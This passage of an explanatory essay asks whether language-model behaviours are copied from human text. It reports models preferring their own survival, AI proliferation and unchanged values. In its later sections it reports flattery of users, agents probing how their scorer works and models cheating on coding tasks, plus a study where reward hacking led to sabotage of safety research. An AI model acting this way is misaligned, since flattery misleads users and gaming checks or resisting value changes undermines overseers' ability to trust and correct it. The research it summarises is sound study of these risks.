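The most widely reported result has the same weakness. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in how questions are presented can greatly alter the preferences models express. When they repeated a comparison of this kind and allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o usually gave one.

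One humanlike pattern in the answers is very probably copied. GPT-4o valued delayed money roughly according to

*present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)*

GPT-4o's choices show hyperbolic discounting. If the discount rate *k* is 0.2 per month, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,100 next month, which has a present value of about $917. But if both payments are delayed by another year, their present values are about $294 and $306, so the larger payment is worth more. People, pigeons and rats all reverse their preferences in this way. Animals have reason to prefer food sooner, since they may starve or lose it while waiting. GPT-4o has no use for the money, so it probably learned the pattern from people.

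Some of the other answers seem to contradict the claim that AI systems will lack animal motives. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Models moderately preferred outcomes in which AI systems like themselves multiplied, and larger models objected more to future changes in their values. These could be signs of the instrumental motives that Bostrom predicted. But people often write about wanting to survive and stay themselves, and have written many stories about machines that want the same, so copying from human writing explains the answers at least as well. Larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force, which would be surprising if they were acquiring an animal's drive for dominance.

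### Human biases in reasoning

Language models make some of the same errors as people. One is the decoy effect, in which adding a poor option makes a similar but better one more attractive. A customer choosing between a small and a large coffee becomes more likely to buy the large one if the menu also offers a medium that costs almost as much.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces biases like this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of how to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the same models several times with different random settings, and swapped the instruction examples between models. They scored each resulting model on many biases and grouped the models by their scores. Models with the same pretraining had similar biases even after different fine-tuning, and the random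 settings made only a small difference.

This is what we would expect if the models copied their biases from human text, but it doesn't prove that they did. Limited computation might also push any learner towards similar shortcuts. This is a real possibility because Sharoni Shafir, Tom Waite and Brian Smith (2002) found decoy effects in honeybees and grey jays, which couldn't have learned them from human text. Looking for the same effects in systems trained without human data would be a better test than comparing more language models.

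Copying can't easily explain biases that are stronger in models than in people. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to language models and human volunteers. People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, and the models did so even more. Unlike the volunteers, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so they could recommend opposite actions in the same dilemma. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model from before and after its training as a chatbot, and concluded that this training was probably responsible. "No" may be a safe answer for a company's product, which would make this bias a result of training pressure.

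### Emotion concepts

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had internal representations of 171 emotion concepts. They started with a list of emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity. These representations responded to the emotional tone of a conversation and affected the model's behaviour. For example, strengthening the representation of desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers called these "functional emotions" and did not claim that Claude feels anything.

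*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these findings with what neuroscientists know about human emotion. Each emotion concept has its own consistent representation in Claude, whereas human fear or anger has no uniform signature in the brain and varies from one occasion to another. Emotions also reorganise a person's attention, speed of decision and motivation, so a frightened person notices different things and decides faster. Claude's representations alter its output without a comparable change in how the whole system works.

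Copying explains this combination of likeness and difference well. To predict what an angry character will say next, a model has to represent anger, and it learns to do so from the words people use for feelings. Its representations should therefore follow our vocabulary more closely than they follow our brains, and they seem to. However, part of this result comes from the method, because the researchers began with a list of words and might have missed any state that has no name.

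The representations could still matter for safety. An AI that copied the concept of desperation may act like a desperate person when it is failing at a task, even if it has nothing to lose. People who rely on its work are affected in much the same way whether it feels something or only imitates desperate characters.

### Flattery and the search for what the scorer rewards

Karpathy expected language models to seek users' approval and to guess what earns reward in a task. Both behaviours were already familiar when he wrote this in 2025, so the evidence for them is consistent with his account but tests it only weakly.

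There is strong evidence that AI models flatter their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively agreeable, and said that one cause may have been a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming others. Participants still rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more.

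People flatter each other too, so the models probably learned to flatter from human text. But they flatter more than people do, which copying alone would not lead us to expect. This fits the idea that training on approval strengthened a habit they already had. Their motive also seems unlike a human one, such as a courtier's wish to gain a position or avoid punishment, because chatbots often flatter strangers who can do nothing for them once the conversation ends.

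The search for what a scorer rewards is harder to compare with animal behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident the previous month seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. This fits Karpathy's account and doesn't require the system to care about the problems themselves. A model could also have picked up the idea from people, since students who study past exam papers instead of the subject behave similarly.

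An experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) suggests that training pressure and what a model inherits from human text can jointly shape its behaviour. They trained a model on programming tasks in which it could earn reward by cheating. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated nearly all the time, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. The reward was the same in both versions, so reward alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text that people who break rules in one way tend to break them in others, and that it applied this to itself only when its cheating counted as breaking a rule.
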